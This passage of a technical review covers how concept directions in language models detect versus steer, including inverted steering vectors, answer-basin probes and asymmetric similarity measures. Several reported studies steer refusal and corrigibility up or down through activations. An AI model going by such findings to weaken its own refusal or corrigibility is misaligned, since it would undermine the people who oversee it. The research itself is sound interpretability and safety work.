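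Gangloff calls this comparison only indicative, because the models, layers and measured effects differ. The starting probabilities also differ. Going from 22% to 72% multiplies the odds by about nine. The same factor would raise a word's probability from 1 in 10,000 to only 9 in 10,000, a change too small to notice in a short text. A vector can therefore strongly affect a choice that was already fairly likely without visibly introducing a topic that was absent.

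Gangloff suggests another reason why emotions are easier to write, though no experiment has tested it. An emotion affects the tone of a text, and therefore many of its words. In a mathematical text, the most likely next words are often connectives such as "so" and "therefore", which are the same whatever the concept.

Writing vectors are poor detectors. In the smaller model's chains of thought, the writing vector of a concept's name weakly predicted that the name would appear 64 tokens later, with an AUC of 0.59 against earlier passages in the same chain, compared with 0.53 for the preceding words alone. Removing the writing vector from newly written tokens made the model write the name less often, by 33 to 41 percentage points, but the text still expressed the concept in other words.

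### What a low cosine can show

Other researchers have found small cosines between directions that detect and directions that steer. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) trained probes to detect which values a text emphasizes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe directions had cosines of 0.01 to 0.09 with directions that did change the model's emphasis. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 for hallucination in four models, even though its detection direction separated real from invented items perfectly.

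But *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* also found that the cosine did not predict how well a behaviour could be steered. One problem is that the cosine between a probe and a steering vector depends on the units of the activation's entries. Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0.1) and the probe's weights are (0.1, 1). Their cosine is about 0.2, and so is their dot product. If the first entry is expressed in units ten times smaller, the steering vector becomes (10, 0.1), and the probe's weights must become (0.01, 1) to give each text the same score as before. The model, the effect of steering and the dot product are unchanged, but the cosine falls to about 0.02.

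Gangloff's cosines predicted the ranks better, probably because they concern one token's score at one layer of one model. For a complex behaviour such as refusal, no single gradient describes the whole response, so a failed attempt to steer is better evidence than a low cosine. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tried to steer with hallucination probes and corrected 0% of the errors, which suggests that those probes detect something that accompanies the error without causing it.

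The difference between the two roles also matters when researchers transfer directions between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps from one model's activations to another's. A steering vector goes through the forward map, but a probe must go through the transpose of the reverse map because it scores activations instead of moving them. Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Transferred steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 model pairs, although nine of the pairs were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria.

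### Vectors that suppress what they detect

Steering with the detecting direction can suppress a concept, not just fail to produce it. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) found vectors that detect a concept well but reduce its expression when added. They call these inverted steering vectors.

In the two-entry example, suppose the later layers also subtract the first entry from the score of "dog", perhaps to avoid repeating a word. The concept vector (3, 0.2) detects dogs as before. But a push of length 1 along it now changes the score by (5×0.2 − 3)/3.01, or about −0.66, which makes "dog" less likely.

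Torop and colleagues worked with the outputs of single attention heads. For each head, they took the difference between its mean output on texts that show a concept and on texts that don't. They count such a vector as inverted if it meets three conditions:

- It separates the two kinds of text with a high AUC.
- The highest average concept score from subtracting the vector exceeds the lowest from adding it by a large enough margin.
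- The concept score falls fairly steadily as the strength goes from negative to positive. They measure this with a rank correlation.

The third condition excludes vectors whose effect goes up and down unpredictably. The second and third conditions apply only to strengths that leave the output intact.

They tested five concepts (refusal, truthfulness, myopia, corrigibility and wealth-seeking) in one model each from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Olmo 3 families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, the researchers selected three inverted and three regular vectors on one set of multiple-choice questions and measured them again on another. One vector in Qwen detected wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97, yet the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell with each increase in the vector's strength. The 45 inverted vectors show that the effect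 occurs in every combination, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, because the researchers picked the strongest cases.

The sign of the effect is visible in later heads before the model writes anything. Adding a vector always raises the score on that vector in the head where it enters. Torop and colleagues then looked at later heads that also detect the concept, and measured

κ = (average change in the later head's concept score) / (standard deviation of that score across questions)

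If steering lowers a later head's average score from 1.2 to 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.6, κ is −0.5. They measured κ at several steering strengths, calculated the slope of κ against strength, and averaged the slope over the later heads. A positive average means the later heads respond as if the concept were present, and a negative average means they respond as if it were absent.

This average separated inverted from regular vectors with an AUC of 0.91, and its sign alone classified 82% of them correctly. Torop and colleagues treat it as a symptom of inversion, not an explanation. Its advantage is that it can be computed from the questions alone, without generating answers for a judge to rate.

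They used it to correct inference-time intervention, a common method that pushes the heads that best detect a concept all in the same direction. They tested promoting and suppressing each concept in each model, for a total of 30 experiments. Reversing the push in heads with a negative average improved the results in 27 of them, by 0.9% to 138%. The three failures were all in Qwen, where, for example, the original method scored 0.91 at promoting truthfulness and the corrected one scored 0.86. The improvement in the other experiments is good evidence that the standard method had been pushing some heads the wrong way.

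Inverted vectors differ from an older problem, in which a vector works for most inputs but has the opposite effect on some. According to Torop and colleagues, Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that such inputs made up between 3% and 50% of examples, depending on the model, dataset and layer, and attributed them to accidental correlations in the data. In 2025, Braun and colleagues found the problem mainly with vectors that separated the two kinds of text poorly. An inverted vector separates them well but has the wrong effect on average. Reversing its sign therefore helps, whereas reversing a vector that already works for most inputs would make it fail on most of them.

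Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric reason why inputs respond differently to the same vector in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. In their account, each input has an ideal step from its current activation to one that expresses the concept. A vector averaged over many inputs has one part along this step and another at right angles to it. The second part can help or hinder, depending on which other concepts it strengthens. Gao and colleagues argue that a researcher can estimate the size of this part but can't predict whether it will help, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same difference between two activations.

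### Are adding and subtracting mirror images?

In the linear approximation, they are, because α(g · v) only changes sign when α does. The visible effects can still be unequal, because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. Suppose steering adds 2 to the log-odds of mentioning a concept, or subtracts 2:

| Starting probability | After adding | After subtracting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
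| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

Adding the vector has a larger effect when the concept is rare, and subtracting it has a larger effect when the concept is nearly certain. An experiment that starts from only one kind of text could therefore find an asymmetry that comes from the text rather than the vector.

On texts about the child concept, Gangloff's judge detected the removal of the parent but not its addition. Subtracting the parent's vector at an intensity of 0.36 gave a net preference of −0.18, meaning that the judge more often chose the unsteered text as being about the parent. But random directions gave −0.11, so most of this effect may come from disturbing the text. Adding the vector gave net preferences between −0.12 and 0.07, and every interval included 0.

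Word counts do not support the idea that removal works better. At an intensity of 0.55, adding the vector raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to 0.73 per 100 words, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.33. The increase is slightly larger than the decrease, but it amounts to less than one extra mention in a 200-word text, which a judge could easily miss. Gangloff's calibration also showed that, in texts about the child, the judge recognized inserted sentences about the parent only if they named it. Removal may therefore appear to work better because the judge misses some of the added references to the parent.

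Sentiment allows a more direct comparison, because both directions have a clear meaning. In an appendix to *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a small version of Gemma 2 responded to positive and negative prompts while the researchers added either a positive-minus-negative vector or its exact reverse. The table gives the share of steered answers that a classifier scored as expressing the prompt's own sentiment more strongly than the unsteered answer did:

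| Vector added | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive minus negative | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Negative minus positive | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues call this pattern an asymmetry because each vector works better on one kind of prompt. But the effects of adding and subtracting are close to symmetric. If ties are rare, a score of 0.16 on negative prompts means the first vector made about 84% of those answers more positive. Likewise, the second made about 79% of the answers to positive prompts more negative. Averaged over both kinds of prompt, each vector pushed the text in its intended direction about three quarters of the time.

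*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) gives stronger evidence of a difference. It detects concepts from the signs of individual entries in the activations. Flipping those signs away from a concept suppressed it, but setting them towards the concept did not induce it, because the entries already had the expected signs. Inducing a concept required a nearly separate set of entries, taken from the model's output embeddings, which produced the concept in fluent text 60% to 77% of the time in four models. Disrupting the entries that carry a concept may be enough to remove it, but producing it requires using the entries that later layers turn into words.

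The effect of adding a vector also depends on the activation it is added to. Im and Li looked separately at questions on which the unsteered model already preferred the desired answer. For these questions, adding the difference of means lowered the average probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 7 to 53 percentage points. The vector is the average step from an undesired answer to a desired one, so adding it to an activation already on the desired side can overshoot.

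### Concepts or answers?

Even when steering succeeds, the direction may not represent the concept it is named after. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that directions for correctness, safety and social bias track the probability the model assigns to each answer. An answer basin is the set of all texts the model could write that lead to the same answer, and its mass is their total probability. If "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The answer is Paris" have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the mass for Paris is at least 0.6.

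A capable model usually assigns more probability to correct answers, so a probe trained to detect correctness could be detecting probability instead. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained one probe on answer pairs where the model strongly preferred the correct answer, and another on pairs where it strongly preferred the wrong one. Both sets labeled the answers as correct or wrong. They tested both probes on the same new questions, using four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models and three datasets. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the first probe was more accurate than choosing the answer with the highest average token log-probability, and the second was less accurate.

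They also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which answer in each pair had more mass. On new science questions, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B still picked the correct answer 78% of the time, compared with 50% for average log-probability.

Yu and colleagues found a similar reversal in steering. They averaged the differences between activations for correct and wrong answers and added the resulting vector to a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. The answer the model already preferred gained more, whether it was correct or wrong. The vector was the same in both cases, so its effect depended on the model's initial preference, not on which answer was labeled correct.

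These experiments show that such directions need not follow a dataset's labels, but the directions may still represent some other concept. For example, a direction for "what the model takes to be true" would also favour a wrong answer that the model believes, and the experiments cannot separate this belief from the answer's probability. Most of the experiments also use fixed lists of answers, so the claim does not extend to a topic such as "abelian group", which can appear in a text without being the answer to a question.

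Im and Li's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that steering strengthens whatever the model already prefers. Their vectors lowered the probability of desired answers that the model already preferred, and they infer from the overall improvement that the vectors helped most where the model preferred the other answer. Yu and colleagues' hypothesis predicts the reverse. But the two studies used different models, steering strengths and measures. Yu and colleagues compared changes in log-probability, while Im and Li compared changes in probability. Until someone tests both findings on the same questions, the claim looks too general.

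The models' initial confidence also mattered when Sadeghi and Becker steered them towards saying they did not know. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model had been wrong and unsure, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had been wrong and confident.

### Where steering works

Despite the failures above, steering along a difference of means often works. In Im and Li's tests, 90% of answers were corrigible after adding the vector and 16% after subtracting it. For refusal, the figures were 90% and 20%.

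*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared methods for detection and steering on a larger scale, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The detection test includes difficult cases in which a related word appears in another sense. In the steering test, a judge rates each response from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that mentions the concept constantly but makes no sense gets 0.

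The difference of means was among the best methods for detection, while prompting was the best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. A prompt is not a direction, so this result does not show that some other direction would have steered better. The researchers' own method, ReFT-r1, is more relevant because it trains a single vector both to detect a concept and to steer towards it. It was competitive on both tasks, which suggests that one direction can serve both purposes reasonably well if it is trained for both.

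Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both detection and steering in AxBench, but that ranking is not settled. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that they can outperform simple baselines at steering Gemma 2 9B, as measured by AxBench's ratings.

Probe weights can also steer a model's output. *RAPTOR* (2026) adds a probe's direction at several layers, with just enough strength to bring the probe's probability to about 0.9999. It reaches this target almost every time, but this is weak evidence that the direction produces the concept, because adding a probe's weights to an activation always raises that probe's score. The better evidence is that RAPTOR controlled the sentiment of generated text more strongly than a rival method at similar quality.

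Most of these successes involve tone, attitude or a choice between given answers, while Gangloff's failures involve specialized content that was mostly absent from the texts. But AxBench covers many kinds of content, so the division is not strict.

### One concept or two

The gap between detecting a concept and producing it involves two directions for one concept, whereas asymmetric similarity involves two concepts compared in both orders. Whether or not steering with a vector for "dog" works, the result doesn't show whether the model represents dogs as a kind of animal.

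There is one mathematical link. If each concept has both a reading and a writing direction, a researcher can measure how much a push along one concept's reading direction raises the score of another's name. Suppose the directions are

| | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| animal | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |

A push along the writing direction for "dog" raises the score of "animal" by (1, 0) · (1, 0) = 1, while a push along the writing direction for "animal" changes the score of "dog" by 0.6×0.8 − 0.8×0.6 = 0. The cosine between the two reading directions is 0.6 in either order. If each concept's reading and writing directions were the same, the two effects would be equal, so the asymmetry comes from the difference between those directions. The older method of keeping two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context, works in the same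 way.

Such a difference could still have other causes. For example, the later layers may produce "animal" more readily than "dog" whichever vector is added, so a researcher would need to compare the result with unrelated pairs of words. Gangloff tested twelve pairs, but only by adding the parent's vector to texts about the child. Also adding the child's vector to texts about the parent would make the experiment an order-swap test for steering, which nobody seems to have published.

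## Do asymmetric measures work better than cosine?

Cosine cannot show the direction of a relation, so researchers have proposed measures that change when the two items are swapped. Simply multiplying the cosine of a and b by the length of a would make it asymmetric, but the result might give the wrong direction. A useful measure should recover the direction of known relations, such as "a dog is a kind of animal", for words absent from its training data. It should also do this better than cosine combined with a simple score for how general or how common each word is, because picking the more common word as the more general one is hard to outperform.

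None of the measures below has clearly met this standard, mostly because their developers did not run the test.

### Learned features

Tversky's contrast model adds the features that two items share, weighted by θ, and subtracts those that only the subject or only the referent has, weighted by α and β. Someone normally has to list the features, but Doumbouya, Manning and Jurafsky (2026), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, let a network learn them. Each feature is a vector f, and an item with vector x has the feature if x · f is above 0. The feature's strength is x · f.

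Suppose there are two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The item a = (2, −1) has only the first, with strength 2, while b = (1, 3) has both, with strengths 1 and 3. If a shared feature counts at the lower of its two strengths, the items share 1, b alone has 3 and a alone has nothing. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2,

S(a, b) = 1 − 0.2×3 = 0.4

S(b, a) = 1 − 0.8×3 = −1.4

The dot product is −1 in both orders.

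Gradient descent cannot learn from a yes-or-no test of whether an item has a feature. The network therefore multiplies each answer by the feature's strength, so small changes in a vector change the score smoothly until a feature appears or disappears.

A Tversky layer can replace the linear layer that turns a network's final vector into a score for each possible answer. It compares that vector, as the subject, with one learned prototype per answer, as the referent. Doumbouya and colleagues trained networks of both kinds from scratch:

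| Test | Linear layers | Tversky layers |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species, accuracy (ResNet-50) | 62.84% | 65.20% |
| Handwritten digits, accuracy (ResNet-50) | 99.54% | 99.56% |
| News text, perplexity (GPT-2) | 113 | 104 |
| Parameters in GPT-2 | 124 million | 81 million |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better.

These gains may not come from asymmetry, because the new layers are also nonlinear. *Tversky Neural Networks* points out that one such layer can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on, which no single linear layer can do. In ablations, the researchers change one part of the design at a time, varying the number of features, how strengths combine and which layers share features, but they don't appear to test a version where α and β are forced to be equal.

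There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that asymmetry matters here. If the salience of a set is the sum of its features' salience, the contrast model becomes, as before,

S(a, b) = (θ + α + β)f(A∩B) − αf(A) − βf(B)

The network compares one input a with many prototypes b. The term αf(A) is the same for all of them, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. The weights θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 therefore give the same predictions as θ = 1.6 and α = β = 0.2. Salience may not be exactly additive in the neural version, but a learned α larger than β would still be poor evidence that the asymmetry helped. The layer also never compares the same two items in both orders.

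Earlier work applied Tversky's formulas to word counts. Gawron and Stephens (2015), in *Sparsity and Normalization in Word Similarity Systems*, describe a family of measures with a single weight α. In its simplest form, such a measure is

S(a, b) = f(A∩B) / [αf(A) + (1 − α)f(B)]

In the earlier example, North Korea has 5 features, China has 12 and they share 4. With α = 0.9, the similarity of North Korea to China is 0.70 and the similarity of China to North Korea is 0.35. With α = 0.5, both are 0.47.

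Gawron (2014), in *Improving sparse word similarity models with asymmetric measures*, found that measures of this kind matched people's similarity ratings better and produced better nearest neighbours. He attributed the improvement to weighting the rarer word's features much more heavily. But if the rarer word always gets the larger weight, the score no longer depends on which word comes first. With North Korea as the rarer term, it would be 0.70 in both orders. Gawron's result is therefore better evidence for accounting for word frequency than for treating similarity as directed.

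Rahnama and Hüllermeier, in *Learning Tversky Similarity*, learned a version of Tversky's ratio model from pairs of images labelled similar or dissimilar. The model did well on two datasets, but the labels don't distinguish how similar A is to B from how similar B is to A, so they contain no asymmetry for the model to recover.

### A classifier's mistakes

If a classifier often mistakes one word for another, the two are probably similar. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Word Similarity*, use this idea in a measure they call Word Confusion. They take BERT's vectors for words in Wikipedia sentences and train a logistic regression to identify which word each vector came from. They then give it the average vector for word j, written eⱼ, and record the probability of word i:

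sim(i, j) = p(i | eⱼ)

The table compares the rank correlations of both measures with human ratings:

| Ratings | Cosine | Word Confusion |
|---|---|---|
| MEN | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| WordSim-353 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

These datasets give one rating per pair, so they can't test whether similarity is asymmetric. The improvement may instead come from correcting for BERT's anisotropy. Unlike plain cosine, a trained classifier can give less weight to the few directions in which BERT's vectors vary most.

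The evidence on direction is one example. The classifier is more likely to take a cat for an animal than an animal for a cat. To see what could produce this, let wᵢ be the classifier's weights for word i, bᵢ its constant, and Zᵢ the softmax total when the input is eᵢ. Then

log [p(i | eⱼ) / p(j | eᵢ)] = (wᵢ · eⱼ − wⱼ · eᵢ) + (bᵢ − bⱼ) + (log Zᵢ − log Zⱼ)

Zhou and colleagues note that the weights for a word approximate the word's own vector. If the two were identical, the first bracket would be 0, leaving only the difference between two numbers, one for each word. The constant bᵢ also tends to be higher for words with more training examples, so the classifier could favor "animal" over "cat" because "animal" was more common in training. Giving every word the same number of sentences would rule out that explanation, but Z could still produce a ranking.

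### Regions instead of points

Some researchers represent each concept by a region, so that the region for "animal" can contain the region for "dog". Order embeddings do this with inequalities. In one version, a is a kind of b if every entry of a is at least as large as the matching entry of b, and violations incur a penalty:

E(a, b) = Σ max(0, bᵢ − aᵢ)²

Suppose "dog" is (3, 2, 0), "animal" is (2, 1, 0) and "furniture" is (0, 0, 2). The penalty is 0 from dog to animal, 2 from animal to dog and 4 from dog to furniture. Ranking by generality alone would count furniture as a hypernym of dog, but this measure does not.

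Hyperbolic cones use the same idea in curved space. Each general concept has a cone that opens away from the centre, and more specific concepts should lie inside it. The asymmetry comes from the cones, because hyperbolic distance is symmetric.

*PROMPT2BOX* uses boxes to represent the prompts that people give to language models. The box for "writing an adventure story" should lie inside the box for "writing a story". The score is the share of a's box that b's box covers:

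p(b | a) = volume(a∩b) / volume(a)

If "dog" is a box of area 2 inside an "animal" box of area 8, the score from dog to animal is 1 and the score from animal to dog is 0.25, because each score is the overlap divided by the area of the first box. As with conditional probabilities, the ratio of the two scores depends only on one number per item, in this case its area. But the overlap also indicates whether the items are related, so a large "furniture" box that doesn't overlap the "dog" box scores 0 with it.

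The researchers trained an encoder, which turns a prompt into a box, on about 203,000 examples. Some of these were chains of increasingly general prompts that GPT-4.1 had written. They then tested it on FollowBench, which has groups of prompts with different numbers of constraints. Given a prompt, each method had to find another from the same group with more constraints:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
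| Vectors, compared by cosine | 0.640 |
| Cosine multiplied by a difference in vector length | 0.012 |
| Hyperbolic distance | 0.659 |
| Boxes | 0.738 |

Part of the advantage seems to come from the boxes themselves. Without any training data about which prompts imply others, boxes still outscored vectors, 0.687 to 0.627.

The method that scored 0.012 multiplies a symmetric measure by a generality score, which is probably a bad way to combine them because a prompt with an extreme vector length can score higher than every prompt in the right group. A fairer baseline would use cosine to find the most similar prompts and then choose one with more words, since extra constraints usually make a prompt longer.

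The paper does compare box volume with prompt length, but as predictors of how well language models' responses score. More specific prompts tend to be harder for the models, so a good measure of specificity should predict these scores. The error was 45% lower with box volume than with length on one dataset and 18% lower on another. Box volume therefore seems to capture something that length does not, though these tests did not involve judging which of two prompts includes the other.

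### Divergences with separate roles

A Bregman divergence starts from a convex function φ, one that curves upwards. Its value for x and y is the gap at x between φ and the straight line that touches φ at y:

D(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ∇φ(y) · (x − y)

Here ∇φ(y) is the slope of φ at y. If φ(u) = u³ for positive numbers, D(2, 1) is 8 − 1 − 3 = 4, while D(1, 2) is 1 − 8 + 12 = 5. The divergence is never negative and usually depends on the order of its arguments.

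In *Role-Aware Neural Convex Divergence Heads for Asymmetric Representation Learning*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) learn φ with a neural network. They also multiply the specific item's vector, x, by a learned matrix, P, and the general item's vector, y, by another, Q, and compute the divergence D(Px, Qy). Training leaves x and y fixed. It makes the divergence smaller for true pairs than for pairs with a random wrong target, and smaller in the true direction than in reverse.

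Direction accuracy is the share of true pairs that score better than their reversals. Guessing gives 50%.

| Dataset | Bregman alone | With separate roles | Unrestricted network | Order embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperLex (words) | 39% | 90% | 91% | 91% |
| WordNet (words) | 79% | 84% | 85% | 82% |
| SICK (sentences) | 56% | 65% | 67% | – |
| SNLI (sentences) | 65% | 83% | 87% | – |
| Gene Ontology (biological terms) | 92% | 94% | 94% | 95% |

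On HyperLex, the plain divergence was asymmetric but preferred the wrong direction more often than the right one.

The separate roles explain most of the improvement. In a further set of runs on HyperLex, giving both items the same matrix left accuracy at 31%, while transforming only the general item raised it to 76%. Whether φ needs to be a learned function is less clear, because Huang and colleagues did not test the two matrices with ordinary squared distance. Half the squared distance expands to

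½|Px − Qy|² = ½|Px|² + ½|Qy|² − x'P'Qy

The last term is a bilinear score. The other two each depend on only one item, so this version could get the direction right by ranking items, without relating them to each other.

The learned version may do this too. Its divergence from "celery" to "food" is 0.16, and the reverse is 1.93. A model that had only learned that "food" is often the more general word would show the same pattern. Measuring the divergence from "hammer" to "food" would help separate the two explanations. In one set of runs, the training never compared a pair with its reverse, and direction accuracy was still 67% to 70% on the three datasets tested. A model could reach that accuracy just by learning which items are typical targets.

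Huang and colleagues report no baseline based on frequency or length, and they do not say whether the test words were absent from the training data. In SNLI, the entailed sentence is usually the shorter one, so counting words might predict the direction well. Without these checks, the results show that a trained measure can learn direction from fixed vectors, but not that it learns more than how general each word or sentence is.

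### Comparing continuations

Liu, Trager and colleagues, in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, represent the meaning of a text by the probabilities a language model assigns to all its possible continuations. They compare texts through operations on these probabilities, and they present identifying the direction of logical entailment and of hypernymy as uses for the method. It works with any pretrained left-to-right model and needs no special prompt or further training.

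The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard formula for comparing probabilities, shows how direction can arise. It is also a Bregman divergence:

KL(a, b) = Σ P(t|a) log [P(t|a) / P(t|b)]

The sum runs over the continuations t. Suppose only three are possible:

| Continuation | After "The dog" | After "The animal" |
|---|---|---|
| barked | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| slept | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| flew | 0.01 | 0.30 |

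With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.53 from dog to animal and 0.92 from animal to dog. The second is larger because "flew" is a likely continuation for animals and almost impossible for dogs. The divergence should often be larger from a broader concept to a narrower one it includes, but the same asymmetry can also appear between unrelated words if one has more varied continuations.

Theory may also predict the wrong sign. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) tested whether language models' probabilities show that one sentence implies another. The probabilities did so well above chance across many datasets and models, but in the opposite direction to the theoretical test that inspired the experiment. The theory had not adequately accounted for how often people write redundant things, for example when they explain themselves. Anyone who reads direction from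 a model's probabilities should therefore check the sign on relations whose direction is known, and then test it on others.

### Which measures can audit an existing model?

An auditor wants to know what a deployed model has already learned, so measures that require training a new model are of little use. The continuation method suits auditors best because it uses the deployed model's own probabilities and doesn't need access to its activations. Comparing vector lengths also needs no training, but it requires the vectors and can give only a ranking.

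Word Confusion and the role-aware divergence need training but leave the original vectors unchanged, so they work as probes and need the same controls as other probes. If one of them recovered direction for new words better than frequency did, the vectors would have to contain the relevant information. Huang and colleagues used GloVe word vectors and sentence embeddings, so their results do not show whether a current chatbot's activations contain that information.

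Boxes are harder to use in an audit because *PROMPT2BOX* also retrains the model that encodes the prompts. If the box for "writing a story" contains the box for "writing an adventure story", that may reflect the added training examples rather than the encoder's original representations. Tversky networks trained from scratch have the same problem. Adding a Tversky layer to a fixed network avoids retraining the network, but according to a third-party summary of *Tversky Neural Networks*, it lowered accuracy on birds from 40.25% to 38.73%.

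### When cosine is enough

Asymmetric measures have no advantage when the question is only whether two things are related, and training a measure to detect direction can make it worse at answering that question. In *PROMPT2BOX*, one version of the boxes scored 0.775 on FollowBench, better than the main version, but was worse at judging whether two texts had similar meanings. The researchers recovered some of this ability by adding examples that linked the two kinds of training data.

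Huang and colleagues found a larger cost when they tried to predict which papers cite each other. Ranking accuracy is how often a cited paper scores better than a random one:

| Measure | Ranking accuracy | Direction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 92.5% | 50.0% |
| Hyperbolic distance | 93.4% | 50.0% |
| Role-aware divergence | 87.3% | 55.3% |
| Bilinear score | 88.5% | 52.1% |
| Unrestricted network | 92.1% | 54.6% |

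The role-aware divergence and the bilinear score lost at least four points of ranking accuracy compared with cosine, while the unrestricted network lost only half a point. None of the three got the direction right much more often than chance. A graph-based encoder might change this, since all the measures used fixed descriptions of the papers.

Cosine also needs no labelled pairs or training, so researchers have one fewer way to build the answer they expect into the measure. Its known faults often have simpler fixes than switching to an asymmetric measure. For example, when the vectors are anisotropic, researchers can remove the directions with the most variance.

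Direction can then come from a separate source. Papers almost always cite older papers, so combining cosine with publication dates would probably get the direction of most citations right while keeping cosine's better ranking. For words, the corresponding baseline is cosine combined with word frequency, and a new asymmetric measure is worth the extra training only if it outperforms that baseline.
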